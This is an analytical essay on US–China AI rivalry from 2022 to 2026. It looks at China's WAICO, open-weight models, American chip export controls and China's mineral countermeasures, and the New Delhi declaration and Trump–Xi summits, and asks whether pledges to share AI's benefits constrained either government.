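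WAICO also fits awkwardly with point 11 of the Action Plan, which describes the UN as "the main channel" for digital governance. WAICO's members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, but Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an independent body outside the UN system. China might use WAICO for practical projects that the UN cannot afford, but it could also move decisions there when the UN's larger membership is inconvenient.

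### What Xi offered in Shanghai

Xi opened the 2026 conference on 17 July. Stan (2026) wrote in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that this would be his first appearance there in person. Xi called WAICO a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) sets out the help he promised over the next five years. China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries, open cooperation centres with groupings such as the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and promote the use of Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI, in 30 countries.

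These promises are easier to check than anything in the Action Plan, but the training is modest. It comes to 1,000 places a year, or about seven per country if China spread them evenly over the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. A place might be a week's seminar or a master's degree. If each cost $10,000, the five-year programme would cost $50 million, or about 0.03 percent of the value of China's core AI industries in 2025, which Xinhua put at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion).

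The weather system may do more good than the courses. Even without a data centre, a fishing village that gets a day's warning of a cyclone can bring its boats in.

Even if China keeps all these promises, they give the United States little reason to slow down, because Xi made his offers to developing countries. A course in Shanghai for officials from Cameroon, for example, would not make an American official less afraid of a Chinese victory.

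### The strategy at home

In August 2025, a month after the Action Plan, China's State Council issued "AI Plus", a programme for spreading AI through the Chinese economy and society. Its targets include 70 percent "penetration" for AI agents and devices with built-in AI by 2027. The United States Studies Centre notes that the programme does not explain how to measure this and leaves regions and institutions to find their own methods. The programme aims for AI to be used throughout China's economy and society by 2035.

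These aims are more about using AI at home than surpassing rivals, so AI Plus on its own is hardly a strategy for dominance. But it continues the 2017 plan, which set a goal of world leadership by 2030. According to Xinhua's figure, China passed that plan's 2030 target for the core AI industry five years early, although the figure and the target may not cover the same companies.

The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan are more competitive. They call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, and for China to take the lead in industrial uses of AI. They also call for faster development of uncrewed and "intelligent" combat forces. The Party published the recommendations on 28 October 2025, four days before Xi told the APEC leaders that AI should benefit people everywhere.

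China had shown some of those forces the month before, when the army displayed uncrewed aircraft, land vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing on 3 September. Nothing in the Action Plan or the published summaries of the WAICO agreement would have required China to change any of them. The American texts likewise require no changes to American forces, but a universal promise that omits weapons leaves out the uses of AI that the other side fears most.

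The Chinese government also wants to do without American chips. In 2025 it told its largest AI companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, not to buy chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, citing concerns about security and remote access. The Action Plan asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", but this instruction was itself such a barrier. Beijing may have judged that using weaker chips for a few years was better than relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time. Huawei was raising its output of advanced chips, and Alibaba and Xiaomi were designing their own.

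### Why Beijing wants WAICO

Chinese officials describe WAICO as development policy. On 26 October 2026 Guo said that global governance could not become fairer until the Global South had more capacity of its own, according to Xinhua's Turkish-language report *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*. China had just released a progress report on its 2024 capacity-building plan. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), discusses the gaps that WAICO might fill and presents it as giving developing countries a stronger voice.

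There is some support for this account. China's offers have grown from ten workshops to thousands of training places to be provided by a deadline, and a weather-warning system for poor countries is unlikely to be very profitable. But a state that wanted only goodwill could also easily afford such help, so it doesn't show how much Beijing would give if the cost were high.

More people outside China see a bid for influence. The United States Studies Centre thought that China wanted to become "the AI partner of choice", particularly over the United States, and that working through the UN might soften opposition to its ambitions. La Verità ran the headline *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of artificial intelligence. Europe is lagging behind"). The Chinese outlet Caixin Global also links WAICO to Beijing's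 ambition to lead in global AI standards and infrastructure.

Training can support both development and influence. Suppose a hospital manager from Laos spends three months in Shanghai learning to use Chinese diagnostic software. She goes home better at her job, and when the hospital has money for a new system, she will probably recommend the one she knows. If members also agreed to recognise each other's safety assessments, as point 12 of the Action Plan suggests, a Chinese company could sell the software in Laos without a second round of tests. Wu describes a similar cycle inside China, where wide use gives companies data and practical knowledge to improve their products.

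*Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's *The Business Times*, objects to the Western tendency to dismiss WAICO as a show and argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without official authority. That seems right if members buy Chinese systems, but less so if they take the training and keep buying from the cheapest supplier.

Western critics' warnings about Chinese influence are of little use to a poor country's health ministry if it can't afford another supplier. The United States Studies Centre expected China to offer many Indo-Pacific countries the most cost-effective hardware as well as free models, and thought a rival offer from Australia or the United States would need large investments. It also suggested that Australia might consider joining WAICO along with like-minded countries.

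American export controls provide another motive. In his Shanghai speech, Xi warned against stretching the concept of national security too far and said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo. La Verità reports that he openly criticised restrictions on advanced chips. A Chinese research institute quoted by PolicyCN contrasts an inclusive path for the world, based on WAICO and open-source AI, with an American one based on export controls and exclusive groups. This oversimplifies the difference, since American companies also publish open models and China has its own export controls.

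WAICO would be a poor way for China to get chips, though. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the essential chipmaking equipment, were not among the July signatories, and Beijing would not accept Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, as a member state. At best, the organisation makes the export controls look selfish to countries that have no vote on them. China's order to stop buying Nvidia chips also suggests that Beijing would want WAICO even if Washington lifted every restriction.

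Sovereignty may explain the organisation's design better than chips do. Guo said in October that every country had the right to the basic capabilities it needs to develop AI independently, and to follow a path suited to its own conditions. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* reports that an ethics plan released at the 2026 conference under the guidance of China's industry ministry likewise asks countries to govern AI in ways that suit their national circumstances. This position would appeal both to a democracy that wants its own privacy law and to a government that wants to use face recognition on protesters without foreign criticism.

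Respect for sovereignty also means that China gives up little by leading WAICO, because an organisation that leaves each member's choices alone will not inspect Chinese laboratories or question the army's drones. I think influence and sovereignty together explain more of China's record than the export controls do, because in its 2017 plan, five years before the main American chip restrictions, China was already asking for a larger role in AI governance and for help in spreading AI along the Belt and Road. The development motive is probably real as well, but China has not yet had to choose between it and the others.

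### Open models

Chinese companies have also shared open-weight models, which are much more valuable than training places. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can download, run and adapt the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that allows commercial use. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a headline beside the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

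This is close to what economists call a public good. A university in Nairobi that downloads a model takes nothing away from one in Lima. It can keep patients' records on its own computers, train the model further in Swahili and continue using it if Kenya's relations with Beijing break down. A customer who can use an American model only through the developer's servers has none of these protections.

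Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. If each of the 2.8 trillion parameters in Moonshot's model is compressed to half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.4 trillion bytes of memory. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centres, holds 80 billion bytes, so a user would need at least 18 of them to run the model. Many universities in poor countries could not buy or power such a machine, but they can rent time on someone else's or use smaller, less capable open models that run on an ordinary computer.

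Open releases also win users. Programmers who build on a Chinese model learn how it behaves and report its faults, and companies that adapt it may later pay the developer for support. A firm short of chips has another reason to publish its weights, because it can't serve millions of customers from its own data centres and open weights let others run the model on their own computers. DeepSeek's low prices also put pressure on American competitors. Dawn adds that Beijing has adopted DeepSeek's models as part of a push for "algorithmic sovereignty", so the releases serve a domestic aim too.

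The releases come closer to passing the test of restraint than anything else China has offered, since American engineers can download the weights and learn from them. But private companies made most of the release decisions, and their commercial reasons would have been enough without any official talk of humanity. DeepSeek published R1 six months before the Action Plan. The releases probably also sped up the race, since the White House encouraged American open models partly to compete with them.

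Neither government has resolved the danger of open weights. A developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and users with modest skills can often remove its safeguards. Point 5 of the Action Plan calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities, which would help careful users but do little about users who ignore them.

No Chinese pledge requires the sharing to continue. Alibaba has published many of its models but not Qwen3-Max, its largest of 2025. A company that pulls ahead of its rivals has more to lose by publishing, and the Chinese government could restrict the release of models it considered sensitive. If the sharing stopped, the university in Nairobi would keep the model it had already downloaded but would have no right to the next one.

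## Chip export controls as a test, 2022–2026

Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a published AI model. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to decide which advanced chips China may buy. These rules ban the sale of listed goods to particular countries or require a license for it.

The controls are a good test of the American pledges. Each change has a date, so anyone can check whether it came before or after a declaration. The controls mainly target one rival, and the US government, which writes them, endorsed the G20 principles, the Bletchley Declaration and both General Assembly resolutions of 2024. They are also expensive. When Washington stopped sales of one chip in April 2025, its maker, Nvidia, expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders.

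If the pledges had restrained Washington, it would have loosened the controls, or held back from tightening them, and accepted a smaller lead. But selling chips also earns money, so loosening the controls is evidence of the pledges' influence only if profit or a concession from China does not explain it better.

### Measuring a chip

American rules rank chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Operations on longer numbers take more work, so multiplying by length puts different kinds of calculation on one scale. Since October 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China.

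| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 49% |
| H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 330% |

A second measure, performance density, stops companies from avoiding the threshold with small, fast chips. It divides TPP by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, which gives about 2.9 for the H20. The controls also cover chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia had plainly designed the H20 to stay under these limits, as it fell short of the first pair by 32 points of TPP and the second by 0.3 of density.

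TPP does not measure memory performance. The H100 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, but the H20 moves data in and out of its memory faster, and memory speed often matters most when a finished model is answering questions. The H20 was therefore poorly suited to training large models but well suited to running them.

### Three rounds under Biden

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the purpose of the controls in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first of them. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Schmidt's Commission had asked for a lead of two generations. Sullivan's aim has no upper limit, so it would justify another restriction no matter how far behind China fell.

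The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes the controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. According to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and some of the machines that make them. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both the 4,800 threshold and a limit on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its products and sold them to China as the A800 and H800.

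The rules of October 2023 dropped the limit on connections, which brought both chips under control. They also required licences for exports to about forty other countries, to prevent resale. The chip rule took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The United States and China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration sixteen days earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the purpose was to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

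A third round of controls followed on 2 December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists new controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. A Chinese company could now design a good processor and still lack the memory for it. The US also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of restricted buyers. According to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), the aim was to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips with military applications.

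In its last full week, the Biden administration issued two more rules. One required chip foundries and packaging companies to make further checks on their customers. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with stricter terms for riskier destinations (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). It would have largely exempted allied countries and set national limits for most others.

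The diffusion rule came closest to the language of shared benefit. The White House said that orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips would need no licence in most countries, and that many such orders came from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. But this was an exemption from a new restriction, and Chinese buyers could not have used it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Commerce officials argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The decision helped some poorer countries, though the officials justified it on business and diplomatic grounds.

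### The H20 and the H200

A month earlier, in April 2025, the same administration had tightened the controls on China. It told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export licence because buyers might use it in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it told the company it would grant the licences after all.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China had agreed to supply rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China a weaker chip would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Officials had thus given three reasons for the change (the trade deal, China's dependence on American technology and government revenue), and none concerned the benefit of humanity.

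On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. He wrote that the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit American taxpayers, while keeping national security strong. The decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000.

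The government's share rose to 25 percent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes how the chips, made in Taiwan and sold in China, travelled through the United States so that Washington could collect a tariff on them. This route allowed the government to charge an import duty instead of an export tax, which the American Constitution forbids. Huang also defended the sales publicly on national grounds, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that to give up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

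Few H200s reached China at first, and reports in July 2026 still described the shipments as "minimal". Sales then rose, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, with the same total processing performance as 535,000 H20s. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) and Ya Libnan, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

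### Rented chips, November 2026

Chinese companies could also use chips they could not buy by renting time on them over the internet in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules.

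On 16 November 2026 BIS published a rule to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is roughly the capacity of 750 H200s, as Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) notes, or of about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, by the estimate in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.)

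The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under it by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. The rule also covers chips installed years ago if operators start using them for Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems are exempt, so a Chinese online shop can keep renting chips to recommend products.

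The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion to China. American-owned data centres in those countries are exempt if they file reports. A Brazilian university might need a US licence for a chip that an American cloud company could install in Brazil without one. Brazil and Indonesia had co-sponsored both 2024 resolutions on sharing the benefits of AI.

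The official reason for the restrictions was security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says they would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), adds that the United States wants the whole world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. This aim concerns customers, and it is the closest the announcement comes to a universal one.

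Domestic politics probably decided the timing. Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling. American officials suspect the former executive had links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed says it obeys the rules. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened. The board said senior officials had found that Huang posed no risk to national security.

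Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the new rule to the controversy. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* also describes it as an attempt to calm the outcry, designed not to antagonise Beijing too much. BIS stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

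By 26 November Nvidia had suspended some sales to data centres in four of the five countries while operators waited to learn how to apply for licences. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* quotes a cloud executive who complained of "sheer chaos in the region".

### Minerals in return

China has responded partly by restricting exports of materials whose production it dominates. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2023 it required licenses for gallium and germanium exports to every country. In December 2024, a day after Biden's third round of chip controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States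 and tightened its checks on graphite.

Beijing introduced export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 in response to Trump's tariff increases rather than to the chip controls, and extended them that October, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) recounts. They still gave China strong leverage in the chip dispute, because carmakers and arms manufacturers need rare-earth magnets. Lutnick's explanation of the H20 reversal suggests that China got chips partly by allowing magnet exports, and no declaration had ever produced a comparable concession.

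After Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea, China suspended the mineral ban and the October controls in November 2025. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the ban until 27 January 2027, despite the new American rule. Its ban on exports to American military users remained in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher told the newspaper that the controls protect national security and help prevent global instability, much as American officials say of their chip rules.

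Beijing also responded by discouraging purchases. In 2025 it told its large technology companies to avoid Nvidia's chips. When Washington then approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, Beijing limited the imports to reduce the country's dependence, as izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю* reports. The small number of H200 shipments in early 2026 is therefore poor evidence about American policy, because Beijing was also restricting them.

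### The pledges beside the controls

The table sets the main pledges and meetings beside the chip decisions of the same period.

| Period | Pledge or meeting | American chip decision | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | G20 principles, endorsed in 2019 | Tightened: first controls | Military use, a larger lead |
| October–November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Tightened: A800 and H800 | Military use, loopholes |
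| March–December 2024 | Two General Assembly resolutions, Lima understanding on nuclear weapons | Tightened: memory and machines | Military use |
| January 2025 | None | Tightened: diffusion rule, foundry checks | Security, American leadership |
| February–April 2025 | Paris statement, which Washington refused | Tightened: H20 | Use in supercomputers |
| May 2025 | None | Loosened: diffusion rule dropped | Innovation, foreign relations |
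| July–August 2025 | Rival American and Chinese action plans | Loosened: H20 | Trade bargaining, dependence, revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | None | Loosened: H200 | Jobs, revenue, with security conditions |
| February–November 2026 | New Delhi declaration, AI safety channel with China, "minimum guardrails" | Tightened: rented chips and five countries | Security, evasion of earlier rules |

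Universal benefit was not among the main reasons for any of the nine decisions. Officials who tightened the controls mostly cited security, and those who loosened them cited commerce and bargaining. Lobbying does not appear in the last column because officials rarely cite it, but Huang's campaign probably influenced the H200 decision.

The timing also doesn't support the idea that the pledges influenced export controls. The United States loosened its chip controls three times, all between February 2025, when it refused to sign the Paris statement, and February 2026, when it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It let China buy better chips in the year it was least willing to sign texts about humanity, the opposite of what a supporter of the pledges would have hoped. Nine decisions are too few to prove a pattern, though, and a new president and a shortage of magnets explain the change well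 enough.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The rule restricting rented chips took effect the same day (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

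### What the controls did to China

The controls can test restraint only if they matter to the rival. The best evidence that they do is how hard Chinese companies have worked to get round them. These companies would not have rented so many chips in Malaysia if they could have bought equally good ones at home. Some buyers also smuggled chips into China. Nobody knows how many, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated between about 10,000 and several hundred thousand for 2024.

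DeepSeek's experience shows both the gaps in the controls and their effect. The company reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He had a reason to emphasise the bans, since they made his engineers look better, but Chinese officials trying to play down the controls are unlikely to have wanted him to say this.

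Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that by 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China had about 15 percent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese owners may hide theirs. American companies were also spending far more on data centres and would have been ahead without the controls, so the gap does not measure the controls' effect.

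The effect on chipmaking is harder to judge. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon and come only from the Dutch company ASML. But in 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used older machines, probably at high cost, to produce a fairly advanced processor for a Huawei phone. Huawei also obtained large numbers of processor parts from Taiwan through intermediaries, which was one reason for the foundry checks of January 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

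Critics of the controls argue that they gave China a reason to build its own industry. They are partly right, because every restriction made foreign suppliers look less reliable and sent more Chinese customers to Huawei. But the 2017 plan had already named high-end chips as a weakness, and Beijing was subsidising chip factories years before Sullivan's speech. GZERO Media similarly objects to Huang's hope of keeping China dependent on American chips, arguing that China already depended on them, as the smuggling showed, and was investing heavily in replacements anyway.

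The controls have probably set back the growth of Chinese computing power by some years' worth of purchases and made Beijing more determined to do without American suppliers. They therefore helped the United States get ahead, and giving them up would have been a real sacrifice.

### Denying chips for everyone's sake

Perhaps the test is unfair, because a government can want everyone to benefit from AI and still refuse to strengthen a rival's army. Raimondo said in October 2023 that the new rules were meant to keep China from military breakthroughs, not to hurt its economy. China's 2017 plan calls for military–civilian integration, so an American official cannot assume that a chip sold to a university will stay there. If Chinese military AI would make the world more dangerous, denying China the chips could benefit humanity, including Chinese citizens.

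Safety is another argument for the controls. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader far ahead has less reason to cut corners on safety, so a control that widened the American lead might lower the risk of disaster. This works only if the leading companies spend the extra time on safety, but they were also racing one another. The controls could also make the stakes look higher to Beijing, which would raise the risk again.

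The military argument doesn't explain some of the record well. If the H200 was dangerous in Chinese hands, a 25 percent tariff did not make it safer. In November 2026, CNA reports, Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. But a weapons laboratory could do as much with a Blackwell chip in 2029 as in 2026. His condition makes more sense if the aim is to stay ahead, as it was for Sullivan. A defence planner might answer that military strength is relative, so a three-year-old chip does little harm if one's own side has better ones. On that view, though, protecting security is nearly the same as staying ahead, and there is no obvious point at which the controls could end.

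Another difficulty is that the rules are broad. The threshold depends on the chip and the buyer's country, so a Chinese cancer hospital has to overcome the same presumption as a missile designer. The exception for recommender systems shows that American officials can separate some civilian uses when they want to. It covers shopping and social media but not medical research, perhaps because medical research needs the same kind of training runs that officials fear.

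China responds that Washington stretches national security to hold back a competitor. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries. The last complaint has some force, since the rule restricts whom a Malaysian company may serve with machines it already owns.

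Guo and the commerce ministry complained that the rule broke understandings between the two leaders and disrupted supply chains. The ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing did not rest its case on humanity, and neither statement cited the Bletchley Declaration or the General Assembly resolutions, although China had helped to write clauses on open and non-discriminatory business for this kind of dispute. China could not easily appeal to the benefit of all humanity while keeping its own export bans in reserve.

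The military objection does show that the controls are compatible with the pledges. But if American officials could have cited the good of humanity as a reason either to sell China the H200 or to withhold it, they cannot have chosen between the two on the basis of that phrase.

### Controls that might have existed

Washington might have written harsher chip rules without the pledges, though nobody can know. BIS could have banned the H20 in October 2023, or stopped Chinese companies from renting chips three years before it did. Goodwill from Bletchley might have contributed a little to the delay, but Nvidia's lobbying and doubts about the legal power to regulate a service are simpler explanations.

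Official statements are also an imperfect guide to motives. An American official who wanted to loosen a rule for the good of the world would have had reason to talk about jobs and magnets instead, since few members of Congress would have accepted a favour to China on those grounds. The lack of public references to universal benefit therefore shows that officials did not find the argument useful, but not that none of them believed it.

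Personal diplomacy has perhaps had a clearer effect. On the day the November rule came out, reporters asked Trump about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the aggregator HeadTopics, quotes him as replying, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". HeadTopics also relays reports that he put off tougher limits. If those reports are right, his approaching visit to Xi held him back, but the rule still came out two days before he landed.

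## New Delhi, Geneva and the Trump–Xi summits, 2026

In February 2026, the United States voted against a United Nations panel of AI scientists. About a week later, it endorsed a declaration that AI's benefits should be "shared by humanity". Between May and November, Trump met Xi Jinping three times, and the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI accidents. The United States restricted rented chips nine months after the UN vote.

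### What changed between Paris and New Delhi

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year after the Paris summit. The United States and Britain, which had refused to endorse the Paris statement, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China. Some governments added their names after the summit ended. The listed endorsers are 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions.

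The declaration's wording was nearly final before the delegates arrived in New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, differs from the final text only in small corrections and a blank list of endorsers. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, therefore probably knew what his government was about to endorse when he rejected global AI governance there that month.

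| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal-benefit clause | "for all and by all" | "shared by humanity" |
| Who decides | Coordination in international governance, including the UN's planned panel and dialogue | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty", with no mention of the UN |
| Environment | Sustainability, for "people and the planet" | "energy efficient AI systems" |
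| Markets | Innovation without market concentration | Wide adoption, with open-source AI "where appropriate" |
| Safety and security | One paragraph on safety | Security, and "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Work | Good effects on jobs | Voluntary principles for retraining workers |
| Law of war | Part of a "global reflection" | No mention |

The New Delhi text leaves out nearly everything that American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. It does not contain the words "governance", "regulation", "safety" or "risk". The declaration creates or welcomes several international projects, including a charter on spreading AI resources and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI, but it calls them voluntary.

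In the environmental passage, the endorsers recognise AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. They recommend efficient systems partly because cheaper AI would reach more people. Officials who reject climate policy can still support efficient systems to reduce electricity costs.

The declaration also drops the words "inclusive" and "diversity", although it covers access for poorer countries at length. This supports the suspicion that in Paris the Americans objected more to the political associations of those words than to wider access.

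Washington could also read the passages on access as support for its export programme. The declaration calls for all countries to be able to "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens", and a ministry that buys a complete American package of chips and models is doing some of that. The same is true of a ministry that downloads a free Chinese model, so both governments could endorse the sentence while promoting their own countries' AI abroad.

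The United States most likely changed its mind because India's text fitted American policy. The declaration did not require Washington to change its position on the UN, the climate or regulation. This is an inference from the wording, and diplomacy may also have mattered, since both the United States and Britain had reasons to stay on good terms with India.

Britain's decision is harder to explain from the text. Ministers had found the Paris statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration does not discuss global governance, and its paragraph on security is brief and general. If those two complaints had been decisive, Britain would probably have refused again. It may have wanted to stay aligned with the United States, which refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But a less demanding text also gives a government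 less reason to object, so the endorsement does not prove that Britain was following Washington.

The deletions removed a kind of reassurance that matters in Roussel and colleagues' Trust case. At Bletchley, the United States and China had both acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The New Delhi declaration has many more endorsers, but endorsing it does not show whether a government fears any harm from AI.

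### A vote on forty scientists

The UN panel that Washington opposed has very little power. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025, without a vote, in the same resolution that set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The resolution covers only non-military AI, like the two resolutions of 2024.

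The consensus broke down in mid-February 2026, when the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of experts for the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and China voted in favour. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's role and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

The objection makes more sense as a warning about the future than as a description of the panel, whose scientific summaries can't stop a company from training a model. But governments that wanted binding rules would cite the panel's findings, much as they cite the UN's climate reports, and an administration that had already "totally" rejected global governance may have preferred to object early. The vote also helps explain the New Delhi endorsement. Within days, the United States opposed a modest body with a fixed membership and an annual task, and accepted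 a sentence about humanity that created no such body.

Governments held the Dialogue's first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The resolution provided for a summary by the two co-chairs instead of a negotiated text, so delegates could attend without endorsing anything. This helped keep opponents involved, but it also meant that the meeting could not produce a commitment. The same month, China signed the treaty founding its own AI organisation in Shanghai. Brookings titled a background guide for a dialogue on 23 July *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, which could also describe the season as a whole.

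The subject returned to the Security Council on 23 September, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed members on the dangers of AI. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto them, so any limit on advanced AI would have needed the consent of both. Two days later, the White House announced that it had reached an agreement directly with China.

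### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi held their first summit of the year in Beijing in May. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said there that the two countries could talk about AI because the United States was ahead. That reason is very different from the benefit of humanity, and it limits what the talks can achieve. If the talks depend on an American lead, any restraint that narrows the lead also threatens the talks.

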